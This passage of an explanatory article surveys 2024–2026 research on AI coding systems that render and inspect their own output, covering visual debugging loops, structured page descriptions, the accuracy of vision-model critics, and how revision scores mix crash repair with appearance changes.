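A screenshot of an application's opening window will not reveal a broken download page, because someone has to click through to that page first. In *Coding with Eyes* (April 2026), Liu, Huang and colleagues had a model click through the application.

The benchmark contains 984 tasks based on real Linux desktop applications. The model receives screenshots of an application and a written description, and has to build a working copy. An automatic script then clicks buttons, enters text and checks the elements, colours and layout of each page. A task counts as resolved only if the copy passes every step of the script, about nine on average.

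The system, VF-Coder, has three parts, all running on the same model. A planner divides the work. An operator launches the program, looks at screenshots and terminal logs, and clicks and types for up to five steps at a time. When it finds a fault, it stops and reports to the planner, which passes the description to a fixer that edits the code. In one case, the operator opened a download page and found that it displayed incorrectly, and the fixer repaired it.

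With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a 2025 model, direct generation resolved 21.68% of the tasks. Liu and colleagues compared three versions of the loop:

| Debugging stage | Fixing stage | Tasks resolved | Visual score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Text only | 24.79% | 0.519 |
| Sees and operates the interface | Text only | 27.64% | 0.539 |
| Sees and operates the interface | Also gets a screenshot of the bug | 28.29% | 0.558 |

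The text-only version could read the source code and run shell commands. Gemini CLI and Cursor CLI, two commercial tools that worked from text, scored similarly with the same model (24.81% and 25.46%), so the text-only version was not an unusually weak baseline.

Giving the debugging stage visual access to the interface resolved about 28 more of the 984 tasks, and adding the bug screenshot at the fixing stage resolved about six more. Visual input therefore seems to help mainly with detecting bugs. Once the operator has written that a button opens the wrong page, the fixer can usually work from that description. The gain of about six tasks is also small enough that another run might not reproduce it.

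The visual score, by contrast, rose by about 0.02 at each step, so the bug screenshot improved the appearance of the programs as much as the first change did. This makes sense if some visual faults are hard to put into words. A report that the margin looks a bit wide leaves the fixer to guess the right width, whereas a report that the button does nothing is complete. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that bug screenshots help convey visual errors but do little for faults in a program's logic.

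In the first comparison, removing the operator changed what the model could see and also stopped the system from clicking through the program, so some of the 2.85-point gain may come from using the interface. Shende and Camburn sample frames for a similar purpose from animations, which need no clicks.

### Unfinished drawings and intermediate results

The final picture can also hide how a drawing went wrong. In vector graphics formats such as SVG, a program paints shapes on top of one another, and a shape painted too early may vanish behind its neighbours. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Render-in-the-Loop*, therefore show the model the canvas after every step. The model's input and output form one sequence:

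P, C₁, I₁, C₂, I₂, …, C_N, I_N, END

P is the request, which may include a reference image. Cₜ is the code the model writes at step t, usually for one shape, and Iₜ is an image of everything drawn so far. The model chooses the next shape after looking at the canvas, and decides when to stop.

Models that can read images but were not trained to use the extra pictures gained no consistent benefit from them and often did worse. When GPT-5 copied illustrations, the perceptual difference between the copy and the original (LPIPS, where lower is better) rose from 0.345 to 0.388 with the extra pictures. Liang and colleagues found the same general result with Qwen3-VL. They think that existing models have not learned to use a partial canvas when they choose the next shape. A half-drawn picture will also differ from its target even if it contains no mistakes, so the model has to distinguish errors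 from parts that have not been drawn yet.

The result changed when Liang and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL on about 850,000 drawings, split into steps with the canvas shown after each one. On copies of illustrations, its LPIPS score (lower is better) was 0.193, compared with 0.318 for the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. A filter lowered this to 0.178 by rejecting any new shape that changed almost no pixels or nearly repeated the previous shape's code. The filter mostly prevents the model from drawing the same thing repeatedly, such as a leaf, and requires no judgement of the drawing's quality.

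Even so, the method guides a drawing more than it corrects one, because the trained model can only add shapes. Later shapes can cover an early mistake but cannot delete it. The model also receives the small 224-by-224-pixel canvas as just 49 image tokens, so fine details may be lost. Generation took 1.5 times as long with the canvases as without them, almost entirely because the model wrote more code. Rendering took a few hundredths of a second per drawing.

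Intermediate results matter for calculations too. In *Self-Evolving Code-with-Image Reasoning*, published in August, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had models write programs that compute something from a picture, such as how many pixels a photograph has shifted. Some of the bugs would be familiar to people who write chart code. Image files commonly store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. This format has no negative numbers, so subtracting 20 from 10 gives 246, and the program runs normally but prints a wrong answer.

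To find such faults, the model practises on 60 examples of each kind of task. It first reads its failed attempts, including any images they produced, and writes short instructions for next time, such as which intermediate result to render and what a broken one looks like. If several rounds of reading bring no improvement, the model reopens the failed programs, prints their values, renders intermediate images and tests possible repairs against the correct answers.

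On new examples, the instructions raised GPT-5.6-luna's accuracy from 43.0% to 66.6% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 32.6% to 55.9%. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that could read its failures but not rerun them, which reduced Qwen's average gain on a separate validation set from 19.7 points to 13.8. The loss was largest on tasks that involve reversing a shift or other transformation, where the fault tends to be in a value that the program never prints. On perception and counting tasks, reading alone worked slightly better.

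The model uses the correct answers to learn which repairs work, and a further set of answers to decide whether to keep the instructions, so this is not pure self-critique. Even without such answers, a plotting model could print the table behind a bar chart before drawing it, and might then notice a wrong total that looks plausible as a bar, though Yang and colleagues did not test this.

### A structured description of the page

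In most of the systems above, a model has to spot the differences by eye. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiveWorkspace*, published in November, give most of that work to ordinary software. Their system copies web pages from screenshots and keeps two records in the same format. The Target record describes the page that the user wants, and the Current record describes the page that the code now produces. Each record has three parts:

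S = (H, A, L)

H is the hierarchy, meaning which elements belong together. A contains each element's attributes, such as its position, size, text and colour. L describes the layout within each group, such as a row or grid, and the spacing between elements.

For the Target record, image-analysis tools extract regions, text and colours from the screenshot, and the model decides how to group them. For the Current record, software reads positions and styles from the browser. The software then matches elements between the two records by their text, or by their overlap on the page if they have no text. It lists each difference with the current and desired values, and the system also points to the code that probably produces each element. If a heading is too small, the critic sees its current size, the size it should have and where to change it, whereas a critic with a screenshot might say only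 that the heading looks small.

Xiao and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the same first drafts and one round to repair them, and varied only the feedback. The first drafts had a resemblance score of 91.2.

| Feedback | Differences repaired | Resemblance after repair | New faults per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | 34.0% | 91.6 | 14.6 |
| Raw measurements | 41.2% | 89.8 | 13.7 |
| Target record only | 9.9% | 90.9 | 1.3 |
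| Target and Current records | 11.8% | 90.0 | 2.4 |
| Both records and a list of differences | 46.3% | 91.9 | 4.9 |
| All of these and code locations | 53.8% | 93.1 | 5.1 |

The two records contain everything needed to work out the list of differences. Yet GPT-5.2 repaired only 11.8% of the differences when it compared the records itself, and 46.3% when software compared them, so access to the information was evidently not the main obstacle. Given a screenshot, the model repaired about a third of the differences but damaged nearly 15 other elements per page. The repair figures favour the method somewhat, because they count differences in the system's own format. The resemblance score uses the Design2Code measures instead, and on that score the full system leads the screenshot by only 1.5 points.

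Xiao and colleagues also compared the whole LiveWorkspace system with a screenshot loop that made the same number of model calls. With a single call, GPT-5.2 scored 91.2 on Design2Code and 80.7 on ScreenBench, another set of web pages. The screenshot loop, with up to three repair rounds, raised those scores to only 91.8 and 81.2, a gain of about half a point, much like that from self-revision in 2024. LiveWorkspace scored 93.6 and 83.2. A stronger model can make up most of the difference with a single call, as Claude Opus 4.8 did by scoring 93.2 and 83.4.

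Keeping the Target record also helped over several rounds. In a test on 50 pages, LiveWorkspace held its score at around 92.2 for five rounds, while a version that rebuilt the record before each round ended at 91.2. The record also makes edits more precise because it links what is on the screen to the code. Xiao and colleagues asked for changes to one of several similar elements, identified by its position on the page, when the elements were in a different order in the code. Direct editing succeeded in 41 of 100 cases and LiveWorkspace in 93.

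The Target record is the weak point because the system has to reconstruct it from an image. The system recovered 93.3% of the text exactly, but only 41.2% of element sizes fell within the allowed error. When Xiao and colleagues built the record from the original page's code instead, GPT-5.2's first drafts scored 97.1, compared with 92.3 when the record came from the screenshot. A wrong size in the Target makes the system change an element that was already right. The method also depends on a browser that can report what it has drawn, so other kinds of program would need a different way to produce the Current record.

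### How coding agents use screenshots

Commercial coding agents can combine several of these inputs. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, Claude Code in the desktop app starts a local copy of a web application and opens it in a browser pane. By default, it checks its changes after every edit by taking screenshots, inspecting the page's element structure, clicking on elements and filling in forms, and it fixes the problems it finds. It can also read the server's logs. This setup is close to the operator in VF-Coder, except that Claude also gets a structured description of the page.

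What the agent can see depends on where it runs. Claude cannot use the browser tools to check its changes in sessions on a remote machine over SSH, so the same model may inspect the page in one session and have only text in another.

The user can supply the missing reference, for example by attaching a design mock-up to the request. Since July 2026, Claude has also been able to open outside websites, including pages that contain designs, in Anthropic's built-in browser. According to Anthropic's *Best practices*, if Claude has no check it can run, "looks done" is the only signal that the work is finished.

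Users can also point to a fault. Anthropic's *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop* explains that they can select an element in the preview and send it to Claude with their comments. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, documents a similar preview from which users can send page elements and error messages to the agent. In both cases, a person can notice the fault, the step where visual input made the most difference to the number of tasks resolved in *Coding with Eyes*.

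Liu and colleagues entered 80 of their desktop tasks by hand into the web version of Kimi Agent, a commercial agent that debugs from screenshots. Its underlying model, Kimi K2.5, resolved 13 tasks without the agent and 15 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. VF-Coder resolved 20 with the same model.

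## How accurately a vision model judges a rendered image

A critic can misread a screenshot even when it is given the right one. Reux and colleagues measured how often this happened in their TikZ study by having people rate the same drawings the critics had judged.

### Editing TikZ drawings

A TikZ program places lines, curves and shapes largely by coordinates, and its code may not label which curve is a fin and which is a tooth. In each task, the generator receives such a program and a request to change something visible. It has to find and change the right commands without altering the rest of the drawing. In an earlier study by the same group, GPT-4o completed only 26% of such edits.

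The 2026 study uses 100 edits. Gemini 3 Flash, at its lowest thinking setting, and the smaller Qwen3-VL-30B each serve as generator and as critic. The simplest critics compare the original and edited programs, their images, or both. Three other critics follow more elaborate procedures, and two are controls, one of which always returns the same sentence.

Reux and colleagues combined these into 20 pairs of generator and critic and ran each pair three times on every task, for up to five rounds. Many loops ended early, so the runs produced 15,345 drawings, about half of the possible 30,000. Many drawings were identical or nearly so, which left 3,907 distinct ones. Where several people rated the same drawing, they agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.898, where 1 is perfect agreement).

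### Precision and recall

Only perfect edits count as correct here. Two measures describe a critic's verdicts. Precision is the share of accepted drawings that really are perfect, and it falls with every false acceptance. Recall is the share of perfect drawings that the critic accepts, and it falls with every false rejection. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

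The table gives the results for the simple critics. Each row uses the cut-off score that gave that critic its best F1, so all the results are a little too high.

| Critic | Generator | Critic sees | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Code | 0.683 | 0.967 | 0.801 |
| Gemini | Gemini | Images | 0.762 | 0.822 | 0.791 |
| Gemini | Gemini | Both | 0.712 | 0.952 | 0.815 |
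| Gemini | Qwen | Code | 0.533 | 0.937 | 0.680 |
| Gemini | Qwen | Images | 0.674 | 0.919 | 0.778 |
| Gemini | Qwen | Both | 0.691 | 0.857 | 0.765 |
| Qwen | Qwen | Code | 0.302 | 0.950 | 0.458 |
| Qwen | Qwen | Images | 0.316 | 0.783 | 0.450 |
| Qwen | Qwen | Both | 0.277 | 0.897 | 0.423 |

Gemini did best when it judged its own drawings from both code and images. It rejected only about 5% of the perfect drawings, but about 29% of the drawings it accepted were flawed.

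An F1 of 0.815 is less impressive than it sounds, because most of Gemini's drawings were already good. One of the elaborate critics scored 0.751 on them with its best cut-off, which was zero and so accepted every drawing. Its precision of 0.601 is the share of those drawings that were perfect.

That share also gives a rough estimate of false acceptance. Suppose that 60 of 100 drawings are perfect. With code and images, Gemini would accept 57 of those 60. Its precision of 0.712 implies about 80 acceptances in all, so it would also accept 23 of the 40 imperfect drawings, or 58%. With images alone, it would accept about 39% of the imperfect drawings but reject 18% of the perfect ones. These estimates are rough because every pair produced its own set of drawings, but both false acceptance rates are far higher than in Farrag's experiment, where the models accepted only about 1% of buggy programs.

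Qwen could barely tell which of its own drawings were perfect. Between 20 and 24 of its 100 first drawings were perfect, and among the drawings it approved, the share was still only about 30%. Seeing the images barely helped Qwen, but it raised Gemini's precision on Qwen's drawings from 0.533 with code alone to 0.691 with code and images. Judges in other studies also usually do better with images. In *3DCodeBench* (2026), which asks models to build 3D objects in code, judges that read only the code agreed with human votes 52% to 57% of the time, about 7 to 13 percentage points less often than judges that saw renders.

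Reux and colleagues also compared the critics' scores with the full range of human ratings, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated. With code and images, Gemini's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.765 for Qwen's drawings but only 0.448 for its own. A stronger generator makes fewer gross errors, and the errors that remain are harder to detect. Gemini may also score its own drawings too generously. When Gemini read only the code of its own drawings, the correlation was 0.172, even though F1 was 0.801. When most drawings are perfect, F1 can be high even if the critic barely distinguishes between them.

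### More elaborate checks

Reux and colleagues tried three alternatives to asking one model for a single verdict on a drawing. The first lists the properties that the edited picture should have, checks each one in a fresh context, and averages the scores. It gave full marks less often than the simple critics did, but its F1 was lower in every pairing. On Qwen's drawings, Gemini's F1 was 0.578 with this method, compared with 0.765 when it judged the same kind of drawing in one step.

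The second lets the model write Python code to manipulate or analyse the image before judging it. This scored 0.814 on Gemini's drawings, matching the best simple critic, but only 0.669 on Qwen's.

The third critic turns the request into a small program of visual checks. If the user wants a circle to become blue and twice as wide, the program tests the circle's colour and size and combines the resulting probabilities. An image-segmentation model, which outlines the object matching a description, must first find the circle. This was the critic that did best by accepting everything. Its scores for Gemini's drawings had almost no correlation with human ratings (0.003). Reux and colleagues point out that a fixed catalogue of checks cannot cover every request. Each check also relies on a model to find the right object, so the program still depends on a model's visual judgement at an earlier step.

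### What the loop gained

Better pictures are the purpose of all this, and here the two generators behaved quite differently.

With Gemini as its critic, Qwen went from 20–24 perfect drawings to 33–36. Qwen's criticism of its own drawings helped much less, about as much as a control critic that answered every drawing with "The customization is not applied, please apply it." With this feedback, which contains no information about the drawing, Qwen finished with 28–30 perfect drawings. A good part of the apparent benefit of criticism therefore came from trying again, perhaps half of it even when Gemini was the critic.

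Gemini's most accurate verdicts did not come with its most useful advice. It judged Qwen's drawings more accurately when it saw images than when it read only code, but the loop gained 16 or 17 perfect drawings when Gemini could read the code and 11 when it saw only images. A critic that reads the program can say which commands to change, and Qwen evidently needed that guidance.

When Gemini generated the drawings, about 75 were perfect before any critique. Its best self-critique, which used only the images, added 2 more. The fixed sentence made its results worse, as one would expect from feedback that labels correct drawings as wrong.

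The other control scored each drawing by its similarity to drawings already rated perfect, which raised Gemini's total to 85. It stopped the loop when a drawing was right and let it continue otherwise. Because the score relies on drawings already known to be correct, 85 is an upper bound on what better stopping decisions might achieve with this model. The comparison suggests that Gemini could often produce a correct drawing within five rounds but could not recognize when it had.

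The study's abstract gives different gains, with 11 to 20 more perfect drawings for Qwen and 5 for Gemini. The 11 matches the gain with the image-only critic, but the 20 and the 5 match no gain in the results, where Qwen's largest is 17 and Gemini's are 2 with self-critique and about 10 with the known answers. The figures in the results are safer to use because each belongs to a particular critic, but they aren't entirely consistent. For Qwen with the known-answer score, the results report a gain of 2 in one place and a final count of 28 to 30 in another.

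### What usable criticism contains

To find out why so much of the criticism was ineffective, Reux and colleagues examined 138 randomly chosen revision steps, each consisting of a drawing, the criticism of it and the next drawing. They stopped sampling when no new patterns appeared.

Some of the criticism was simply wrong. The critic hallucinated, describing things that were not in the picture or the request, or it misunderstood what the user wanted. More interesting is the criticism that was true and still failed. Reux and colleagues describe four ways this happened, which the request to remove the shark's teeth can illustrate:

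- Imprecise criticism does not say where or what the problem is, as in a remark that the mouth looks off.
- Criticism without guidance names the fault but not the remedy. It might report that the teeth are still visible and leave the generator to search the code for them again.
- Incomplete criticism mentions only some of the faults, for instance the remaining upper teeth but not the fin that the last edit deleted.
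- Forgetful criticism loses sight of the request and comments on the drawing in general, perhaps suggesting smoother shading.

In the steps that led to a perfect drawing, the criticism had most or all of the opposite qualities: it said what was right and wrong relative to the request, described each fault in detail, covered everything that needed fixing and stated what to change. This describes successful cases and does not show how much each quality contributes. A prompt that demands all four would be easy to test.

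Good criticism helps only if the generator can use it. In most steps, the revised drawing was no better or worse than the one before. Sometimes the generator didn't act on the feedback, and sometimes it made changes that nobody could see, such as reformatting the code, adding comments or shifting the whole picture. Reux and colleagues attribute this lack of improvement mainly to Qwen's inability to carry out the advice.

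### Finding small changes and faults

The TikZ study tested only two models, both of which now have successors, so its results may not hold for vision models in general. Other work from 2026 tests more models, including recent ones, and helps explain the TikZ results.

*DiffSpot* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 models could identify what had changed between two web-page screenshots. In 3,900 pairs, the researchers had altered one visual property of one element, such as a font size or the roundness of a corner, and checked that no pixels outside that element had changed. Another 500 pairs were identical. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified 40.7% of the changes, and no model reached 23% on the smallest third.

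Of the two critics from the TikZ study, Gemini 3 Flash found 34.4% of the changes and Qwen3-VL-30B found 9.3%. Qwen also reported a difference in 18% of the identical pairs. A critic that rarely sees what an edit did can hardly judge whether the edit was right, which may explain why images helped Qwen's verdicts so little. The pages are also easier to interpret than an unlabelled TikZ drawing.

The number of pixels a change altered did not predict whether models would notice it. Across the 13 properties, its correlation with the share of changes found was −0.08. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 87% of the changes to the alignment of whole rows of content, while the median model identified 4% of changes in line spacing, which can alter more pixels. Zhang and colleagues think detection depends on whether a model can perceive and name the property. They did not test people, who might also miss some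 of the smallest changes.

In that test a model could compare two images. In *ScreenProof*, published in November, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) asked newer models to find faults on a single phone screen, which is closer to what a critic does with a fresh design. They planted the faults by editing the code of clean pages. Some faults are wrong in any design, such as overlapping cards or a label that runs off the screen, while others are wrong only on that page, such as one square-cornered button among round ones. To score, a model had to draw a box around the faulty element that overlapped the true box by at least half.

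| Model | Clean real screens flagged | Clean generated screens flagged | General faults found | Style faults found | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 18% | 18% | 38% | 41% | 35% | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 82% | 49% | 49% | 22% | 0.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 38% | 36% | 45% | 32% | 25% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 66% | 40% | 26% | 22% | 0.26 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 50% | 45% | 31% | 17% | 20% | 0.22 |

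Every model found fewer than half of the faults of each kind, and most of the boxes they drew marked something other than the planted fault. Claude Opus 5.5, at medium effort, found the most faults but also flagged most of the clean pages. One researcher checked 481 items by hand and found 85 mislabeled, for example a "clean" page that did have a fault. Leaving out the 85 changed no F1 score by more than 0.01.

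In a separate test of text layout, Gemini 4 Argon found 86% of words broken in the middle, but only 17% of labels whose letters touched and 22% of paragraphs that left a single word on the last line. GPT-6.1 Sol's results were similar. A broken word is odd to read, whereas touching letters still spell the right word, so a model that reads text very well may recognize the word without registering its spacing. This explanation is a guess, though it fits the poor results for line spacing in *DiffSpot*. Opus found 73% of the labels with touching letters, but it also flagged 80% of the clean pages, so a developer could not rely on its objections.

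Deciding whether a screen has a display problem is easier than locating the problem. On 600 real Android screenshots, half of them with display problems, Gemini 4 Argon reached an F1 of 0.86 and an accuracy of 84%. It still flagged 28% of the normal screens as faulty, and Opus and Sol flagged more than half of them.

### Faults that one screenshot cannot show

Some faults don't appear in the image the critic sees. In *Interaction Scaling*, Li and Shi (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, draw 15 dense academic-style figures. A vision model checked a screenshot of each against a list of requirements and rated 14 perfect, but software that read the position of every element from the browser found that only 3 had a clean layout. In one figure rated perfect, two section titles were drawn on top of each other.

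The judge missed layout defects partly because the screenshot cut off anything past the edge of the frame. Li and Shi also think the model cannot resolve small overlaps. However, the listed requirements were about content, so the judge may have overlooked some ugly layouts because it was not asked about layout. Measurement can also flag defects that a person would not notice, as it did when Codex measured rectangles around labels, but here direct inspection confirmed that most of the figures were visibly broken.

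They then used each instrument as the critic. One round of revision based on the measured positions reduced layout defects by 73% in slides and 74% in figures. One round based on a vision model's reading of the screenshot increased defects in slides and seemed to increase them in figures too. The measurements provided both the feedback and the final score for the first method, which biases the comparison in its favour, but this bias does not explain why the screenshot critic made slides worse.

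For an animation, the missing information is usually movement. In *CodingVBench*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge from eight frames whether an animation did what the prompt asked. On a mixture of code-drawn animations and AI-generated videos, Sol agreed with human verdicts 92.7% of the time and Sonnet 93.9%. But people judged 230 of the 239 code-drawn animations successful, so a model that accepted all of them would agree with people 96.2% of the time. Sol accepted eight of the nine failures, and Sonnet's agreement figures imply that it did the same. Nine failures are too few to estimate reliably how often either model misses one, but they show that a model can agree with people on most animations and still accept most of the failures.

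To get more failures, Zhu and colleagues took working animations and edited the code to remove the requested event, for example by redirecting a moving object so that it never reached its target. Sol scored each of the 50 edited versions lower than its original. It was less reliable when it had to accept the original and reject the edited version. In the 10 pairs where an object missed its target, Sol got both verdicts right in 7 and Sonnet in 4.

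Sol judged these edits much more accurately when it saw more frames. With one frame, it got both verdicts right in 2 of 10 pairs where the actor had frozen and in none where the action ran backwards. With eight frames, it got both right in 9 of the frozen pairs and 10 of the reversed ones. Its agreement with people on the ordinary videos rose by less than two points from one frame to eight, so a developer who relied on that figure would have concluded that one frame was nearly enough.

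Sol could rank two versions correctly and still put the line between pass and fail in the wrong place. Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, where they introduced errors into AI-generated images. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, were more reliable at choosing the better of two images than at scoring a single image. When they scored a single image, some kinds of error left the score unchanged more than half the time. Sometimes a model described the error in its explanation but did not lower the score. A loop that stops at a perfect score relies on single-image scoring, which is the less reliable of the two methods.

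### Lenient and strict critics

The TikZ critics accepted too much, while the screen critics in *ScreenProof* objected too much. They used different models, but that does not seem to be the main reason for the difference. In the TikZ study, Qwen3-VL-30B approved most of its own faulty drawings. In *VISTA-Bench* (2026), a close relative, Qwen3-VL-32B, checked rendered text against the intended text. It agreed with human labels on 75% of 200 samples, and most of its errors came from being too strict. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) also reports a judge that passed slightly fewer animations than people did.

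A likelier reason is that the critics are asked different questions. The TikZ critic has to decide whether one requested change is present, which encourages it to say yes to anything that roughly resembles the change. The screen critic has to say which elements are wrong, which suggests that some are, and a phone screen has dozens of elements it could flag. Farrag found a small, similar effect in code review, where asking for a fix made models reject more correct programs. None of these studies tests both questions on the same model with the same images, so this explanation is an inference. If it is right, a developer can reword the prompt to trade missed faults for false alarms, or the reverse, but this won't improve the critic's ability to see what is in the image.

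A model can also show restraint because it fails to notice errors. In *VisAudit*, Liu, Kahirov and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,900 charts with planted flaws and 300 correct charts, and let them inspect and repair the code. Qwen3-VL-235B left the most correct charts alone (72%) but fully repaired only 27.7% of the flawed ones. In *DiffSpot*, the same model never reported a change between identical pages, but it found only 5.1% of the real changes.

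### Diagnosis and repair

*VisAudit* also tests finding a flaw separately from fixing it. Gemini 3.8 Flash fully repaired 68.0% of the charts when it was given a description of the flaw, and 47.4% when it had to find the flaw itself. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 63.1% and 30.8%. Qwen's success rate at repairing a missing legend, which is trivial to describe, fell from 75% to 15% without the description. Wrong chart types were hard to repair even with a description.

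Besides the rendered chart, the models could read the plotting code, the data table and a written summary of what the chart should show. Removing the table made little difference, but removing the summary cut Qwen's repair rate from 27.7% to 9.4% and that of the open model Gemma 4 from 39.7% to 13.1%. Much of the successful diagnosis therefore seems to have depended on comparing the chart with a detailed description of the right answer, which a user who asks for a new chart in one sentence has not provided.

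Sun and colleagues tested how a critic's findings affect repair. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol the code and a screenshot for each of 125 pages. On 85 of them, one element's colour, surface or corner radius differed from its neighbours', and the other 40 were clean. When told only to fix whatever did not match, or to return the page unchanged if nothing needed fixing, Sol repaired 95% of the faults and altered 12% of the clean pages. When given the true diagnosis, it again repaired 95% of the faults and altered none of the clean pages.

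Sol repaired only 55% of the faults when given Gemini 4 Argon's findings. Sol was instructed to fix only the reported problems that were real, so when Argon pointed at the wrong element, Sol left the actual fault in place. It also altered 15% of the clean pages, one page more than with no diagnosis. Sol did worse with Argon's findings than without them, even though Argon had the best F1 of the five general-purpose models in the main test. Argon was more useful when it only decided which pages needed repair and Sol diagnosed the faults itself. Sol then fixed 72% of them.

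If every altered clean page counts as broken, the break-even rule and these figures imply that revision without a diagnosis does more harm than good once more than about 89% of pages are clean to begin with. With Argon's findings, the limit falls to about 79%. Both limits are probably somewhat too low, because Sun and colleagues counted a clean page as harmed if more than 1% of its pixels changed, and some of those changes may have been harmless.

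## Repairing crashes compared with repairing appearance

All the pages in that last test displayed properly before the repair began. In most benchmarks, however, some first drafts crash, so a revision loop must both get the crashed programs to run and improve the pictures that already exist. Researchers often report a single average for both, which can rise even when the existing pictures get worse.

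Suppose a model writes scripts for 100 charts. 75 of them run and produce charts that score 80 out of 100, and the other 25 crash and score zero. The average score is 60. One round of revision then fixes 10 of the crashed scripts, which produce charts that score 80, but lowers the score of each of the original 75 charts by one point. The average rises to about 67, even though every chart that existed before the revision got slightly worse.

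*ChartMimic* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of scoring. In this benchmark, a model receives a chart and must write Python code that reproduces it. A "low-level" score measures how closely the text, layout, chart types and colours match the original's, and a "high-level" score is GPT-4o's rating of how alike the two images look. A script that fails to run gets zero on both.

### The same charts before and after

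Comparing only the charts that rendered both before and after revision separates the effect of repairing crashes from that of repairing appearance. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on ChartMimic in *MM-ReCoder*, before training their own model to revise charts. They gave five existing models one round of revision. If the first script ran, the model received the rendered image and a request to make the chart look more like the original. If the script crashed, the model received the error message.

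| Model | Render success rate | Low-level score, all charts | Change on charts rendered both times | Improved | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71.5% → 74.3% | 56.2 → 57.2 | −0.36 | 8.1% | 13.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 89.5% → 93.2% | 72.3 → 75.9 | +0.22 | 15.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.8% → 85.5% | 65.1 → 66.6 | −1.03 | 6.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 93.2% → 95.5% | 80.9 → 81.3 | −0.26 | 13.4% | 13.5% |
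| GPT-4o | 94.0% → 96.7% | 81.8 → 82.9 | +0.85 | 22.4% | 12.0% |

The overall score rose for all five models, but three of them, on average, slightly worsened the charts that already worked. A higher overall score therefore doesn't show that a model can improve a working chart. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained 3.6 points, the most of any model, but only about 0.2 of those points came from charts that had rendered from the start.

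Qwen3-VL-8B had the largest rise in render success and the largest loss on charts that already rendered, degrading more than twice as many as it improved. The charts it recovered from crashes also seem to have been poor copies. If crashes scored zero, recovering that many charts at its usual quality would have added about nine points, but the overall score rose by only 1.5. Scripts may tend to crash on the charts that are hardest to reproduce, which would explain the poor copies.

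GPT-4o is the exception. It improved nearly twice as many charts as it degraded, and most of its small overall gain came from charts that already worked. Tang and colleagues say that existing models show a negative improvement on such charts, but only three of the five do. GPT-4o's gain of 0.85 is larger than the 0.30 that their own trained model achieved.

The low-level score is computed from the drawing commands, so a chart with overlapping text can still get full marks, and a revision that separates two colliding labels may not raise the score. The high-level score is more likely to reflect such a repair because GPT-4o bases it on the image. On charts that rendered both times, the high-level score fell by 0.70 for Qwen3-VL-8B and rose by 0.27 for Qwen3-VL-235B and 1.76 for GPT-4o. Revision therefore made very little net difference to the larger Qwen model's charts, and its two scores moved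 in opposite directions. GPT-4o may have had an advantage on the high-level score because it judged its own revisions.

Not every gain in score is easy to see, either. Tang and colleagues examined the charts whose scores had risen under their trained model and could easily see an improvement in 76.5% of them.

In 38% of the charts that Qwen3-VL-8B made worse, the model made a wrong diagnosis, such as seeing a difference from the original that did not exist. In 48%, the diagnosis was right but the new code did not fix the fault, and in the remaining 14% the model fixed the fault but broke something else. Qwen3-VL-235B made fewer wrong diagnoses (21%) but broke something else more often (34%). For both models, the most common failure was a correct diagnosis followed by code that did not fix the fault.

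### Earlier tests on charts and web pages

In 2024, the ChartMimic and Design2Code benchmarks had already suggested that only the strongest models benefit from looking at their own output. Yang and colleagues showed GPT-4o and four sizes of the open model InternVL2 their own code and the chart it produced, and asked them to reflect on the result. The overall score in this table averages the low-level and high-level scores.

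| Model | Render success rate | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.2% → 95.2% | 81.2 → 84.8 |
| InternVL2-76B | 83.2% → 82.5% | 58.5 → 61.1 |
| InternVL2-26B | 69.3% → 69.0% | 44.4 → 43.9 |
| InternVL2-8B | 61.8% → 56.8% | 36.6 → 31.1 |
| InternVL2-2B | 52.5% → 35.5% | 23.5 → 16.9 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to reasoning ability, which they think a model needs before it can reflect usefully on its output. The render success rates also help explain the pattern. Because crashes score zero, dividing the overall score by the render success rate gives the average score for the charts that rendered. For the smallest model, that average rose slightly, from 44.8 to 47.6. Its revised charts may have been no worse than its first ones, and it lost points because about a third fewer of them rendered. The charts that still rendered were perhaps the easier ones, so the small rise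 is not good evidence of improvement. For the 8B model, both the render success rate and the average for rendered charts fell.

The 76B model improved even though slightly fewer of its charts rendered, so crash repair cannot explain its gain. By the same arithmetic, about half of GPT-4o's 3.6-point gain came from additional charts rendering and half from better charts.

Si and colleagues' web-page results were also better for the stronger models. Human raters compared 100 of the pages and judged that self-revision helped GPT-4V but made no substantial difference to GPT-4o, whose first attempts already contained most of the text and layout.

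A browser will display almost any HTML, so a bad revision of a web page rarely causes a crash. But it can leave the page blank or nearly blank, which may have happened with the open model DeepSeek-VL-7B. After revision, its scores for matching elements, text, position and colour all dropped to between 41% and 46% of their earlier values. The text score compares only passages that the software has matched between the two pages, and it was above 75 in most of the tests of open models. Here it fell from 93.4 to 38.9. Such similar drops look more like the result of over half the pages losing all their recognizable text than of every page becoming a little less accurate, which would probably have lowered the four scores by different amounts.

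### Repairing crashes from error messages alone

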